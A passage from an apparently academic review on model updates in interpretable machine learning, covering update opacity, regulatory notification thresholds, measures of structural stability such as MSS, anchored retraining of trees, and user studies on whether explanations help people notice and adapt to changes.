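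Babic and Cohen have since moved closer to reliabilism. In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), they and Savulescu argue that simple models are hard to build for data such as text and images. They propose that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for using it. They compare such a model to paracetamol, which people trust although scientists don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Trust in medicines rests largely on clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

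The comparison with medicines works less well for models that change. Researchers test a particular drug, and a manufacturer that changes the formula can't rely on the old trials. Similarly, evidence that one version of a model is reliable may not apply to the next.

Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair formula for allocating donor organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People who understood the formula would trust it less. But the example also supports transparency. If an update had added the sports car rule, anyone who read the formula could have spotted it, whereas a test of average performance might have missed it.

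### The double-standard objection

It might seem unfair to demand that users be able to follow an AI model's updates, since human experts often change their minds without explaining why to their colleagues. Committees also revise medical guidelines, and the doctors who follow them may not know the reasons.

Hatherley responds that unexplained changes cause problems wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice to doctors about protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which left many of them confused and distrustful. Hatherley thinks AI models are more worrying because a small update can change their outputs dramatically and a single model may influence millions of decisions. A human expert can also answer questions about why their advice changed.

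This last point is weaker than it looks. Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations by observing that people rely on experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts actually reached their judgements. They see no reason to hold post-hoc explanations to a higher standard.

Babic and Cohen argue that it is reasonable to ask developers for models whose route from input to output anyone can trace, when such a model would do the job, because developers can build them. They think it would be unreasonable to require judges to identify what really motivated their decisions, since judges often can't.

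### Telling users about the changes that matter

Hatherley originally defined the problem in terms of experts' ability to explain a changed output. In *Update Opacity* (2026), Ferrario and Hatherley redefine it in terms of whether users understand enough about the change to respond appropriately, which doesn't have to include how the model works internally. Users may lack this understanding because nobody recorded the change, because they can't get to the record in time, or because the record is too technical for them.

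On this view, more information can leave users worse off. A doctor who received a notice about every small change would struggle to pick out the few that affected her patients. She might also have no time to read an interpretable model during an emergency. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose telling users only about changes that matter for their role.

They start from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Before selling a system that the Act classifies as high-risk, a provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the legal requirements. By their account, a later change is a "substantial modification" if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. The system then needs a new assessment.

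Retraining that the provider planned, assessed and documented in advance does not count as a substantial modification. An update can therefore be permitted and still leave doctors with wrong expectations. Ferrario and Hatherley's proposal is mainly about such updates.

Under the proposal, the provider chooses several measurable aspects of the system, such as its accuracy, its robustness and how well human oversight works. The measurements at time *t* form a list, *m*(*t*), which places the system at one of a few levels. In a simplified example that uses only accuracy, the boundaries between three levels are at 0.68 and 0.9. If an update moves the system to a different level, the provider has to consider action such as reversing the update or reassessing the system.

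If the level stays the same, the provider compares the new measurements with those from when the system was first deployed, at time *t*<sub>0</sub>. It tells users about the update at time *t<sub>i</sub>* if

$$\Delta\big(m(t_0), m(t_i)\big) > \varepsilon$$

Δ measures how much the two lists differ, for instance as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The threshold ε depends on where and how people use the system.

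Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate this with a system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient immediately, transfer them to a specialist centre, or monitor and reassess them. Eight months after the system enters use, new firmware on the hospitals' CT scanners changes the data it receives, and the provider retrains it on recent cases. Its overall performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores. Its recommendations for borderline cases also change more often.

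The update is not a substantial modification, and the system stays at the highest level, but the difference in measurements exceeds the threshold. The software then notifies doctors in a short banner that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, and they can tap the banner for details. Staff responsible for oversight receive a structured summary, and auditors can access the full technical record.

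The notices would also help establish who was responsible for a mistake. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine that, four days after the update, a doctor keeps a patient under observation when the patient should have been transferred. The provider can show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff. Without a notice, neither can show that the doctor knew the system had changed.

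The rule works only if the provider measures the right things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the readmission model's overall accuracy rises from 0.95 to 0.98 while its accuracy for elderly patients falls from 0.99 to 0.93. If the provider measures both, the differences add up to 0.09, which exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the doctor gets a notice. If it measures only overall accuracy, the difference is 0.03 and the doctor gets no notice.

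Comparing every version with the original can also miss large changes between consecutive versions. One update could move the measurements almost ε from the original in one direction, and the next could move them to almost ε from the original in the other direction. Users would then experience a change of nearly 2ε without a notice. However, once a system has moved beyond the threshold, even a trivial update triggers a new notice. Comparing each version with the last one users were told about would prevent these repeated notices, but it would still miss the change of nearly 2ε.

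Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future research to test how different notices affect users. Their proposal does not depend on interpretable models, since a provider can run two black boxes on the same patients and report where their recommendations differ. An interpretable model could still help a doctor who sees the banner and wants to know more. She could look up how much the new version adds or subtracts for a patient's age and compare that with what she knows about her own patients.

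## Reading what changed in an interpretable model

If the readmission model is additive, the doctor or developer can find out what an update changed by subtracting the old curves from the new ones. This works only if both versions have the same form, which retraining doesn't guarantee.

### Putting two versions in the same form

The first step is to match the features in the two versions. If only the new version uses a feature, its curve in the old version counts as zero. If a feature has kept its name but changed its meaning, such as a count of admissions that now covers two years instead of one, the two curves aren't comparable.

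Categorical features need a common reference level before two versions of a model can be compared. Suppose the old readmission model uses surgical wards as its baseline and adds 0.2 for medical wards and 0.5 for geriatric wards. The new version uses geriatric wards as its baseline and subtracts 0.5 for surgical wards and 0.3 for medical wards. Every number has changed, but the gaps between wards are the same. If the intercept is also 0.5 higher, the two versions make identical predictions. Côté and Côté therefore give both versions the same reference level before comparing them.

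Curves have a similar problem. Adding 0.3 to the whole age curve and subtracting 0.3 from the intercept changes no predictions. The usual solution is to centre each curve so that its average over the data is zero, and to add its original average to the intercept.

Pairwise terms are harder to handle. As *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) points out, a pairwise term can absorb a single feature's effect without changing the model's predictions. The age curve might then look flat only because the effect of age is inside the term for age and admissions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) gives a procedure for moving whatever one feature can account for out of the pairwise term and into that feature's own curve. For example, if a model consists of the single term *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and both features are spread evenly between 0 and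 1, it becomes:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\big) + \big(x_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big(x_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The right-hand side has an intercept, a straight line for each feature, and a pairwise term that is positive when both features are high or both are low. The procedure's result depends on how common each combination of values is, so a developer should apply it to both versions using the same patients.

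The developer can now subtract the old terms from the new ones. Some differences will be at values that hardly any patient has, so it makes sense to average each term's difference over real patients and rank the terms by how much they changed.

### The Mean Squared Shape function distance

Côté and Côté turn this comparison into a single number, the Mean Squared Shape function distance (MSS). For *n* cases, it is:

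$$\text{MSS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_j \big(f_j^{\text{new}}(x_{ij}) - f_j^{\text{old}}(x_{ij})\big)^2 + \sum_{j<k}\big(f_{jk}^{\text{new}}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - f_{jk}^{\text{old}}(x_{ij},x_{ik})\big)^2\Big]$$

For each case, the formula squares the change in every term and adds up the squares. It then averages the totals over all cases.

Suppose an update raises one patient's age term from 0.4 to 0.9 and lowers the term for prior admissions from 0.7 to 0.2. The changes cancel out, so with an intercept of −2.0 the predicted risk stays at 29%. But the squared distance for this patient is 0.5² + (−0.5)² = 0.5. If every patient's terms moved this much, the MSS would be 0.5, and its square root, about 0.71, would give the size of the change in log-odds.

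The example shows the difference between structural stability, which is how little a model's internal form changes when developers retrain it, and predictive stability, which is how little its outputs change. The model's structure changed, but the changes cancelled out for this patient, so the prediction stayed the same. They won't cancel out for everyone. For a patient of the same age with no prior admissions, the predicted risk rises from 17% to 25%, assuming both versions add nothing for that. A doctor who saw only the first patient's predictions would not know that the model now relies more on age.

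Since the MSS is a sum, a developer can break it down by feature or by patient. The breakdown by patient is important when an update affects a small group. Suppose that 5% of patients are over 80, and an update lowers the age curve by 0.4 for them alone. This adds only about 0.008 to the MSS. Another curve that moved up by 0.1 for half of all patients and down by 0.1 for the rest would add 0.010 and rank above age, even though few doctors would care about such a small change. Averaging over only the patients over 80 would rank age first.

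The formula also leaves out the intercept. An update that changed only the intercept would have a distance of zero even though it changed every prediction, so a developer needs to report the intercept separately.

### Updates to car insurance models

Côté and Côté tested the measure on three public sets of car insurance data, each covering between 100,021 and 183,999 policyholders. For each set, they predicted how often people claim, how much a claim costs, and the total cost. The data had no dates, so they imitated an update by building the old version from a random 70% of the records and the new version from all of them, with some held back for testing. Nothing about the drivers had changed, so any difference between versions came from the additional data and from choosing the model's settings again.

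They compared four classes of model. The generalized linear model (GLM) is the traditional choice in insurance. The generalized additive model (GAM) fits a smooth curve to each numerical feature, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds pairwise terms. XGBoost, a black box, combines many decision trees that are too deep to break down into the effects of single features and pairs, so it has no MSS.

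The researchers measured predictive stability by the average percentage change in a policyholder's prediction, and performance by deviance, a measure of error suited to insurance claims. The table gives results for one dataset, beMTPL97. The ranks are averages over the three quantities predicted, and 1 is the best.

| Model | Structural stability (rank) | Predictive stability (rank) | Performance (rank) | Average change in predicted claim frequency |
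|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.7% |
| GAM | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.2% |
| EBM | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.1% |
| XGBoost | – | 3.3 | 2.0 | 7.5% |

The more flexible models generally predicted better but changed more. The ranks make the gap in performance look larger than it was. For claim frequency, the worst model's deviance was less than 1% above the best model's.

The pattern was different on the other datasets. On a dataset with only four features, the GLM had the best average rank for both performance and predictive stability, while the EBM's terms changed least. On the third dataset, the EBM performed best, but its predictions changed more than XGBoost's, so an interpretable model can be less stable than a black box.

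Côté and Côté then looked at which features accounted for the instability in the claim frequency models on beMTPL97. In the GAM, most of the movement was in the curve for vehicle age, among the oldest cars, which had few training examples. The EBM's instability was spread over many terms. Its curves for vehicle age, policyholder age, latitude and longitude moved most, again mainly at uncommon values.

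Averaging over real policyholders reduces the influence of such rare values but doesn't remove it, because squaring magnifies large changes. In the third dataset, the square root of the GAM's MSS for total cost was 12.2, compared with 0.18 for the EBM. Yet the GAM's predictions changed by 10% on average and the EBM's by 14%. A developer who looked only at the MSS would wrongly conclude that the GAM's prices had changed more on average.

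Pairwise terms were another major source of instability in the EBM. Most of the pairs that contributed heavily to the MSS were present in only one of the two versions. Someone reading the model would have seen whole terms appear or vanish, although both versions described the same population of drivers. Retuning may have contributed, since it raised the maximum number of intervals per feature from 32 to 1,024.

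*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) examines a similar problem in CALM, a model that can give a feature different curves depending on the values of other features. Researchers refitted CALM five times on overlapping samples, each with 80% of the data. For 77% of 376 features, all five fits gave the same result on whether the feature needed more than one curve. For 71%, they also used the same other features to choose between curves. For the rest, at least one fit showed different interactions between features.

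### Trees that reorganize and features that swap weight

Small decision trees are among the easiest models to read, but a small change in the data can produce a very different tree. The standard algorithm, CART, first picks the question that best separates the cases, then repeats the process within each branch. If two opening questions are almost equally good, adding a few patients can change which one CART picks. Each branch then contains different patients, so the later questions may all change too.

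In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) used data from a study of 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer. They trained one tree on half of the training data and another on all of it. The first tree had up to four questions in a row and used five features. The second had at most two questions and used two features, so a doctor who had learned the first tree would have had to learn the second from scratch.

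Two trees can also look different and be the same. A tree that asks about age and then admissions can sort patients into exactly the same groups as one that asks about admissions and then age. Bertsimas and Digalakis therefore list each tree's paths from the first question to a prediction, ignoring the order of the questions. They pair up the paths of the two trees so that the total difference is as small as possible, with an extra charge for paths left over. For features with numerical values, the difference between paths *p* and *q* is:

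$$d(p,q) = \sum_j \frac{|u_j^p - u_j^q| + |l_j^p - l_j^q|}{2(u_j - l_j)} + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}(k^p \neq k^q)$$

Here *u<sub>j</sub><sup>p</sup>* and *l<sub>j</sub><sup>p</sup>* are the highest and lowest values of feature *j* that path *p* allows, *u<sub>j</sub>* and *l<sub>j</sub>* are the upper and lower ends of the feature's full range, and *k<sup>p</sup>* is the path's prediction. Suppose one path covers patients over 75 with a recent admission, its counterpart covers patients over 70 with a recent admission, and ages in the data run from 20 to 100. The difference between the paths is 5/160, or about 0.03. If they also made opposite predictions, the difference would grow by λ, which the researchers suggest setting to twice the maximum depth of the trees.

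By this measure, the two sarcoma trees differed by 11.2% of the maximum possible. That is more than it sounds, because when the researchers deliberately moved a tree's thresholds by 50% on average, the result differed from the original by about 12.5%.

Linear models can also change confusingly because correlated features can swap weight. Suppose the old readmission model adds 0.3 for each admission in the past year and gives no weight to how many days the patient spent in hospital. The new version gives no weight to admissions and adds 0.06 per day. If a typical admission lasts five days, the two versions produce similar scores for most patients, because the two features measure nearly the same thing. A doctor comparing only the weights might wrongly conclude that admissions no longer matter. The scores do differ for a patient who had a single stay of 20 days, for whom the old version adds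 0.3 and the new one adds 1.2.

Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, tested how consistently several kinds of readable model select the same features. They trained 50 versions of each model on overlapping samples from each of ten datasets. Linear models were the most consistent and decision trees the least, while the accuracy ranking was roughly the reverse. The comparison probably overstates the consistency of linear models, since some of them give almost every feature a little weight and so always "use" the same features, however much the weights change. When the researchers compared the order of the weights instead, lasso regression, which drops many features, was generally more stable than ridge regression, which keeps them.

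When a model's structure changes but its predictions stay the same, how much the change matters depends on how people use the model. The doctor who only follows or overrides its advice loses nothing, because its error boundary has not moved either, and seeing the new weights might worry her needlessly. The change matters more to people who act on the model's reasons, like the law school applicant preparing to reapply. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with post-hoc explanations. In its example, a rejected loan applicant raises a low salary, then finds that retraining has made credit score the main obstacle.

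### Anchoring the new version to the old one

Developers can make updates easier to follow by making them smaller. One way is to start training from the old version's predictions, so the new version learns only corrections to them. Insurers call this sequential modelling. In Côté and Côté's study, sequential modelling cut the square root of the EBM's MSS by about half or more in eight of nine cases, and raised it by less than 5% in the other. The average change in predictions fell by 30% to 88% across the EBM and XGBoost models. Performance, measured by deviance, usually worsened by less than 1%, though the EBM's worsened by about 2% in one case.

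Sequential modelling makes almost no difference for a GLM. Training reaches the same best-fitting weights wherever it starts, so the corrections add up to the weights that ordinary retraining would produce.

Developers can also keep the old version's settings (hyperparameters) instead of choosing them again. For the EBM's predictions of claim frequency on beMTPL97, this lowered the square root of the MSS by about a third and raised deviance by only 0.1%. In several other cases the gain was small. Keeping the same pairwise terms as well lowered the square root of the MSS by a further 16.5% on beMTPL97, but often made little difference elsewhere. When the researchers fixed the pairs and let the settings vary, the results ranged from a 34% reduction to a 14% increase. Fixing the pairs alone is therefore unreliable, even though changes in the pairs caused much of the instability.

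Blørstad, Lunde and Blaser (2024), in *Stable Update of Regression Trees*, anchor decision trees that predict numbers. Where ordinary training minimizes the squared error, theirs minimizes

$$\big(y - f_1(x)\big)^2 + \gamma\big(f_0(x) - f_1(x)\big)^2$$

where *f*<sub>0</sub> is the old version, *f*<sub>1</sub> is the new one, and γ sets the strength of the anchor. Suppose a tree predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. A group of patients stayed for 6 days on average, and the old version predicted 4 days for all of them. With γ at 0.5, the new prediction is (6 + 0.5 × 4)/1.5, or about 5.3 days. The researchers also tried a γ that varies, so that the anchor is stronger where the old version was more certain.

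On six datasets, every anchored tree gave more stable predictions than ordinary retraining, and many were also more accurate. This is plausible because single trees tend to fit chance patterns in their training data, and anchoring reduces this. It probably also helped that the old tree was trained on half of the new tree's data, a far larger share than in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

Blørstad and colleagues did not test structural stability, so an anchored tree might give similar predictions for different reasons. Suzuki's *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) addresses this by penalizing changes in the reasons. A tree's reason for a prediction is the set of conditions along its path, such as "over 75 with at least one admission". One form of the penalty counts the features that enter or leave these conditions. Another measures how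 far their cutoffs move, for example from 75 to 78. As in Bansal and colleagues' method, the penalty applies only to cases that the old version got right.

Suzuki tested this on ten datasets, training the old tree on 500 cases and the new one on 1,000. With a weak penalty, the new tree improved on the old one about as much as an ordinary retrained tree did, and its reasons changed less. A stronger penalty preserved more of the reasons but reduced the improvement. Penalizing moved boundaries worked better than counting features. It also kept the choice of features more stable and, on most datasets, substantially raised the compatibility score. Training took at most about twice as long.

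A developer could also apply the penalty only to rules that users trust. If doctors relied on the readmission tree's rule for patients over 75, the developer could protect that rule and let the rest of the tree change freely. Suzuki has not yet tested whether any of this helps users.

Suzuki compared the penalized tree with two incremental tree methods, which adjust the existing tree as each new case arrives instead of starting from scratch. The incremental methods kept predictions fairly compatible, but they generally changed the reasons more than the penalized tree did and were less accurate on these small datasets.

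### Choosing versions that change slowly

A developer can keep the same learning method, train many candidates, and pick one that resembles the old version. Bertsimas and Digalakis did this with trees for six medical problems. They trained one collection of trees on part of the data and a second on all of it, then measured each new tree's average distance from those in the first. In the sarcoma example, the old and new trees chosen this way used the same features, and only one threshold moved, by about 7% of its range.

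Across the six problems, the most stable of the best candidates were 38% closer to the earlier trees than the most accurate ones. Their AUC was 4.6% lower, at 0.76 instead of 0.80. That is a considerable loss, but a developer can choose a tree between the most stable and the most accurate. The stable trees were also 22% smaller, which should make them easier to read.

*Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences* (Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to a series of updates and to other types of model. The developer divides the data into periods and trains a set of candidate models on the data available at the end of each one. A candidate qualifies if its error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 1% and a best error of 0.200, any candidate with an error of up to 0.202 qualifies. The method then picks one qualifying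 candidate per period to minimize the total distance between consecutive versions. This is the same problem as finding the shortest route through a road network, which computers solve quickly.

When new data arrive, the developer builds a new sequence of models and deploys only the last one. In a test with XGBoost, models deployed this way changed less than ordinary retrained models at eight of ten updates, the same amount at one, and more at the first update.

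The researchers tried the method on the records of 168,815 patients from a Connecticut hospital system, using models that predicted whether a patient would die or go into hospice care. The table compares the results for a tolerance of 1% with those from picking the best-performing model each time.

| Model | Reduction in distance between versions | Loss of predictive performance |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47% | 0.5% |
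| Decision tree | 24% | None |
| XGBoost | 23% | None |
| Neural network | 34% | 1.4% |

The percentages in the middle column are not strictly comparable, because each type of model has its own measure of distance. For logistic regression, distance is the squared difference between the weights.

Bertsimas and colleagues summarize their results, which also cover photographs and news headlines, as a 30% gain in stability for a 2% loss of predictive performance. The loss is usually smaller. The 2% figure comes from the loosest tolerance they tried, 10%, and much of it is due to a single neural network that lost 15%. With a tolerance of 5%, the average gain was still 30% and the average loss was 0.6%.

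These estimates of lost accuracy may be too low when conditions change. If the hospital starts visiting elderly patients at home and fewer of them return, the age curve should fall, but keeping the new model close to the old one would hold the curve up. The insurance study could not measure this loss because both of its versions came from the same pool of drivers. Blørstad and colleagues and Suzuki also split their data at random, and Bertsimas and colleagues saw no obvious shift in the hospital's data. Their other two datasets cover school yearbook photographs from 1930 to 2013 and headlines from 2012 to 2018, so fashions and news topics had time to change. With a tolerance of 1%, stability improved by an average of 17% and 18% on those datasets, compared with 32% for the hospital.

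## Whether people use what an interpretable model shows them

Comparing two versions of an additive model can show exactly what an update changed. This helps the readmission doctor only if she notices the change, understands what it means for her patients, and adjusts when she follows or overrides the model. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly one at a time and with people without special expertise.

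### Noticing a change

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, ran the experiments closest to this situation. Online workers made 30 decisions with an AI's advice, 15 before an update and 15 after. In one experiment they judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, using features such as cap texture and gill spacing. In two others they predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. For each case, the workers made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and the two features that contributed most to it, and then made a final prediction.

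The AI was a logistic regression, but participants did not see its weights. They saw only the two features that SHAP, a post-hoc method, picked out. Before the update, the same three patterns recurred. For example, a smooth cap and closely spaced gills always went with a prediction of "poisonous". After the researchers announced the update, all participants got the same predictions, but the explanations differed by group. The high-similarity group saw the two features that the old version would have given. The medium-similarity group usually saw one new feature, and the low-similarity group usually saw two.

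At the end, participants rated how much the new version's features differed from the old version's. In the mushroom experiment, the medium- and low-similarity groups gave ratings about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the high-similarity group did, though the low-similarity estimate was compatible with no difference. The effect was larger in one loan experiment, at 0.29 and 0.42 standard deviations. In the other, the groups' ratings did not reliably differ when all participants were included.

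People noticed more if they had understood the old version. Between the two phases, they answered three questions about the recurring patterns, and only 330 of 1,167 (28%) got all three right. Among those who did, the low-similarity group's ratings were 0.98 standard deviations higher in one loan experiment and 0.48 higher in the other. So most people had not learned three simple patterns well enough to have firm expectations that an update could contradict. Participants also had advantages that a doctor may lack: the researchers told them about the update, made the changes large, and asked whether they had seen any.

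Users may not read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. To test whether participants were paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling them to choose the wrong answer. 87% of the participants who saw that explanation failed the test. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

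The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally spent only a little over half as long on advice that agreed with them as on advice that disagreed. Spending less time did them little harm. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the advice to 72.3% afterwards, close to the AI's 73%, and people who decided within two seconds did no worse than those who took longer.

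Skimming a model's reasons is riskier after an update. A doctor who reads them only when she disagrees with the model's advice could miss a change in the age curve for weeks. If she has stopped forming her own opinion about elderly patients because the old version was dependable, she may never disagree with the advice, and so never read the reasons.

### Understanding what changed

A doctor who looks at the model may still struggle to predict its output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. One group saw a two-feature linear model that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Another group saw an eight-feature linear model with all its weights. Two more groups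 used the same models as black boxes. The models' rounded predictions were identical for ordinary apartments, so only the display differed.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. Their advantage over the other groups was 12 times its standard error, far too large to be explained by chance. The advantage was almost as clear in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high.

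But people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, even worse than people who saw none. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and one of the weights was confusing because it lowered the price for each additional room. Still, eight weights are far fewer than the 30 curves a doctor might have to compare after an update.

Reading a model can also change what people believe about the world. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature model's weights gave estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions, apparently because they had adopted its way of valuing apartments.

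In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this effect with an investment game. Each of 607 participants could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower, getting back 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's predictions, then 10 more alone about the same borrowers as in the first stage. During the middle stage, some also saw LIME's estimate of how much each trait contributed to the prediction.

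The explanations led people to weigh borrowers' traits more as the model did. The AI treated competitiveness as a strong sign that a borrower would not repay, and seeing this made people give it 240% more weight. They also gave patience 95% more weight. They gave 45% less weight to agreeableness, which had mattered most to them at first but hardly affected the AI's predictions, and 27% less weight to the AI's overall prediction.

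In the final stage, after the AI's help had ended, people who had seen only predictions weighed the traits much as they had at the start, but explanations had a lasting effect on how people weighed them. A second study tested whether experts respond similarly by having 153 property professionals estimate the listing prices of German apartments.

Bauer and colleagues found that these lasting changes were subject to confirmation bias. People more readily adopted what fitted their existing beliefs, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. The new beliefs also affected how people approached related tasks. The researchers give the hypothetical example of a loan officer who learns that an AI judges creditworthiness by how people charge their phones, and who then judges his daughter's new boyfriend by how he charges his.

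This could make updates harder to follow. Suppose the readmission doctor learned from the old version's curve that risk climbs steeply after 80, and an update flattens the curve. If the steep curve matched what she already believed, she may discount the new one and keep expecting high risks. A black box would have taught her less about age, so she would have less to unlearn. The investment game experiment did not test this, because its AI never changed.

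Wang and Yin's participants also judged explanations by what they already believed. In a pilot study, 184 people rated credit score, income and loan amount as relevant to default, and the borrower's state and the month of the loan as irrelevant. In one loan experiment, the update replaced irrelevant features with relevant ones. The low-similarity group's trust rose by 0.27 standard deviations relative to the high-similarity group, and its satisfaction by 0.38. In the other experiment, the update replaced relevant features with irrelevant ones, and trust fell by 0.20 and satisfaction by 0.39. The effects on trust were borderline overall, but they were clear and about twice as large among people who had understood the old version. Neither trust nor satisfaction changed reliably when the task involved mushrooms, which most people know little about.

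It is sensible for users to distrust a model that starts to rely on the month of a loan. But a new version may reflect a real pattern that they don't know about, and then distrusting it would be a mistake.

People can also misread the amount of change. Among those who had understood the old version, the more the explanations seemed to have changed, the more accurate they thought the new version was, even though every group received the same predictions. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to be improvements. If so, showing a doctor a long list of changed curves might reassure her when it ought to make her more careful.

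### Relying on the model differently

Trust and satisfaction changed in the loan experiments, but Wang and Yin found no reliable effect of changed explanations on how often people's final predictions matched the AI's. This was true in all three experiments, even among people who had understood the old version. People who said they trusted the model less still agreed with it about as often.

This does not show that users ignore what they see. The new versions made the same predictions the old one would have made, so there were no new errors to learn, and it was not a mistake to keep following the advice as before. Participants also never found out whether a prediction was correct, so anyone who wanted to adjust had no evidence about where to do so.

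Wang and Yin argue that, because the changes they tested were so obvious, subtler ones are unlikely to affect reliance either. That is plausible when only the explanation changes. But when the prediction changes too, an explanation might help a user decide whether to believe the new prediction. Wang and Yin also caution that their results may not apply to experts or to life-or-death decisions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did include large errors. They invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the two-feature model's formula gives

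$$3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = \$1{,}516{,}000$$

The model's price is far too high, because it adds the full amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Everyone could see the number of bedrooms, but in each of the first two experiments, people who could also see the model's weights corrected its price less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

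The researchers suggest two causes. The weights may have distracted people from the odd layout. Participants also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who could see the weights guessed accurately, which may have anchored them to a price that was too high.

The other two experiments support this account. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates. Seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting errors, but it did not make them better. The 800 people in the fourth did not have to guess the model's predictions, and some saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people correct the model less when they got no warning. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the weights made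 no significant difference for them.

Seeing the weights did not help people use good advice either. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the simple model's weights followed its prices no more closely than others followed those of the eight-feature black box. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had just accepted the model's prices.

These results are evidence against expecting users to spot errors by reading a model while they are busy with a case. Reading a model can still be useful in other settings. The researchers found the weak spot by looking at the weight for bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. A hospital could similarly have an analyst study each new version and warn doctors about the patients it is likely to get wrong, so that doctors benefit from the model being interpretable without having to read it.

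Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own prediction first and hiding the model's details until someone requests them. Wang and Yin recommend highlighting the parts of an explanation that an update changed and telling users why. Neither team tested these ideas on an update that introduced new errors.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Many more experiments have tested explanations from models that stay the same. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had an AI's advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had the advice alone. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that 0.09 would be an improvement of less than one point.

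Even this may overstate the benefit, which was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, which included feature contributions, similar examples and descriptions of what would change the prediction, but did not compare interpretable models with black boxes.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, is more favourable to explanations. It found that AI improved people's performance more in studies where the AI provided an explanation. However, those studies may also have differed from the others in their tasks and AI systems, so Haag's comparison with advice alone is better evidence of what the explanations themselves contributed.

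Explanations can help a lot in some cases even when their average effect is small. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes an experiment on detecting deceptive text and finds that all three kinds of explanation tested reliably improved people's decisions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can make people less likely to accept wrong advice.

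In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People took longer to decide, and their decisions were no more accurate. After an update, explanations like these could make a new error more convincing.

An interpretable model's exactness is lost on a user who skims what it shows, or who accepts it because it sounds right.

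### The missing experiment

None of these experiments updates both an interpretable model and a black box so that each makes new errors, then compares how quickly users relearn. Players of the Marvin game had to learn new errors without seeing how Marvin worked. Wang and Yin's participants saw explanations change but had no new errors to learn, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not update their models. Hatherley's prediction that opacity slows users' recovery still needs a direct test.

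The apartment task could provide one. Participants would decide whether to accept or override a model's price, and would learn the true price after each decision. Halfway through, an update would make the model more accurate overall but give too much weight to bathrooms, so that it overpriced small apartments with several of them. Two groups would see the same predictions, but only one would also see the model's weights before and after the update. People know about apartment prices, unlike the arbitrary rules of the Marvin game, so they could recognize a suspicious weight.

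The researchers could then add up what the update cost each group over the next *N* decisions:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{N} (q^* - q_t)$$

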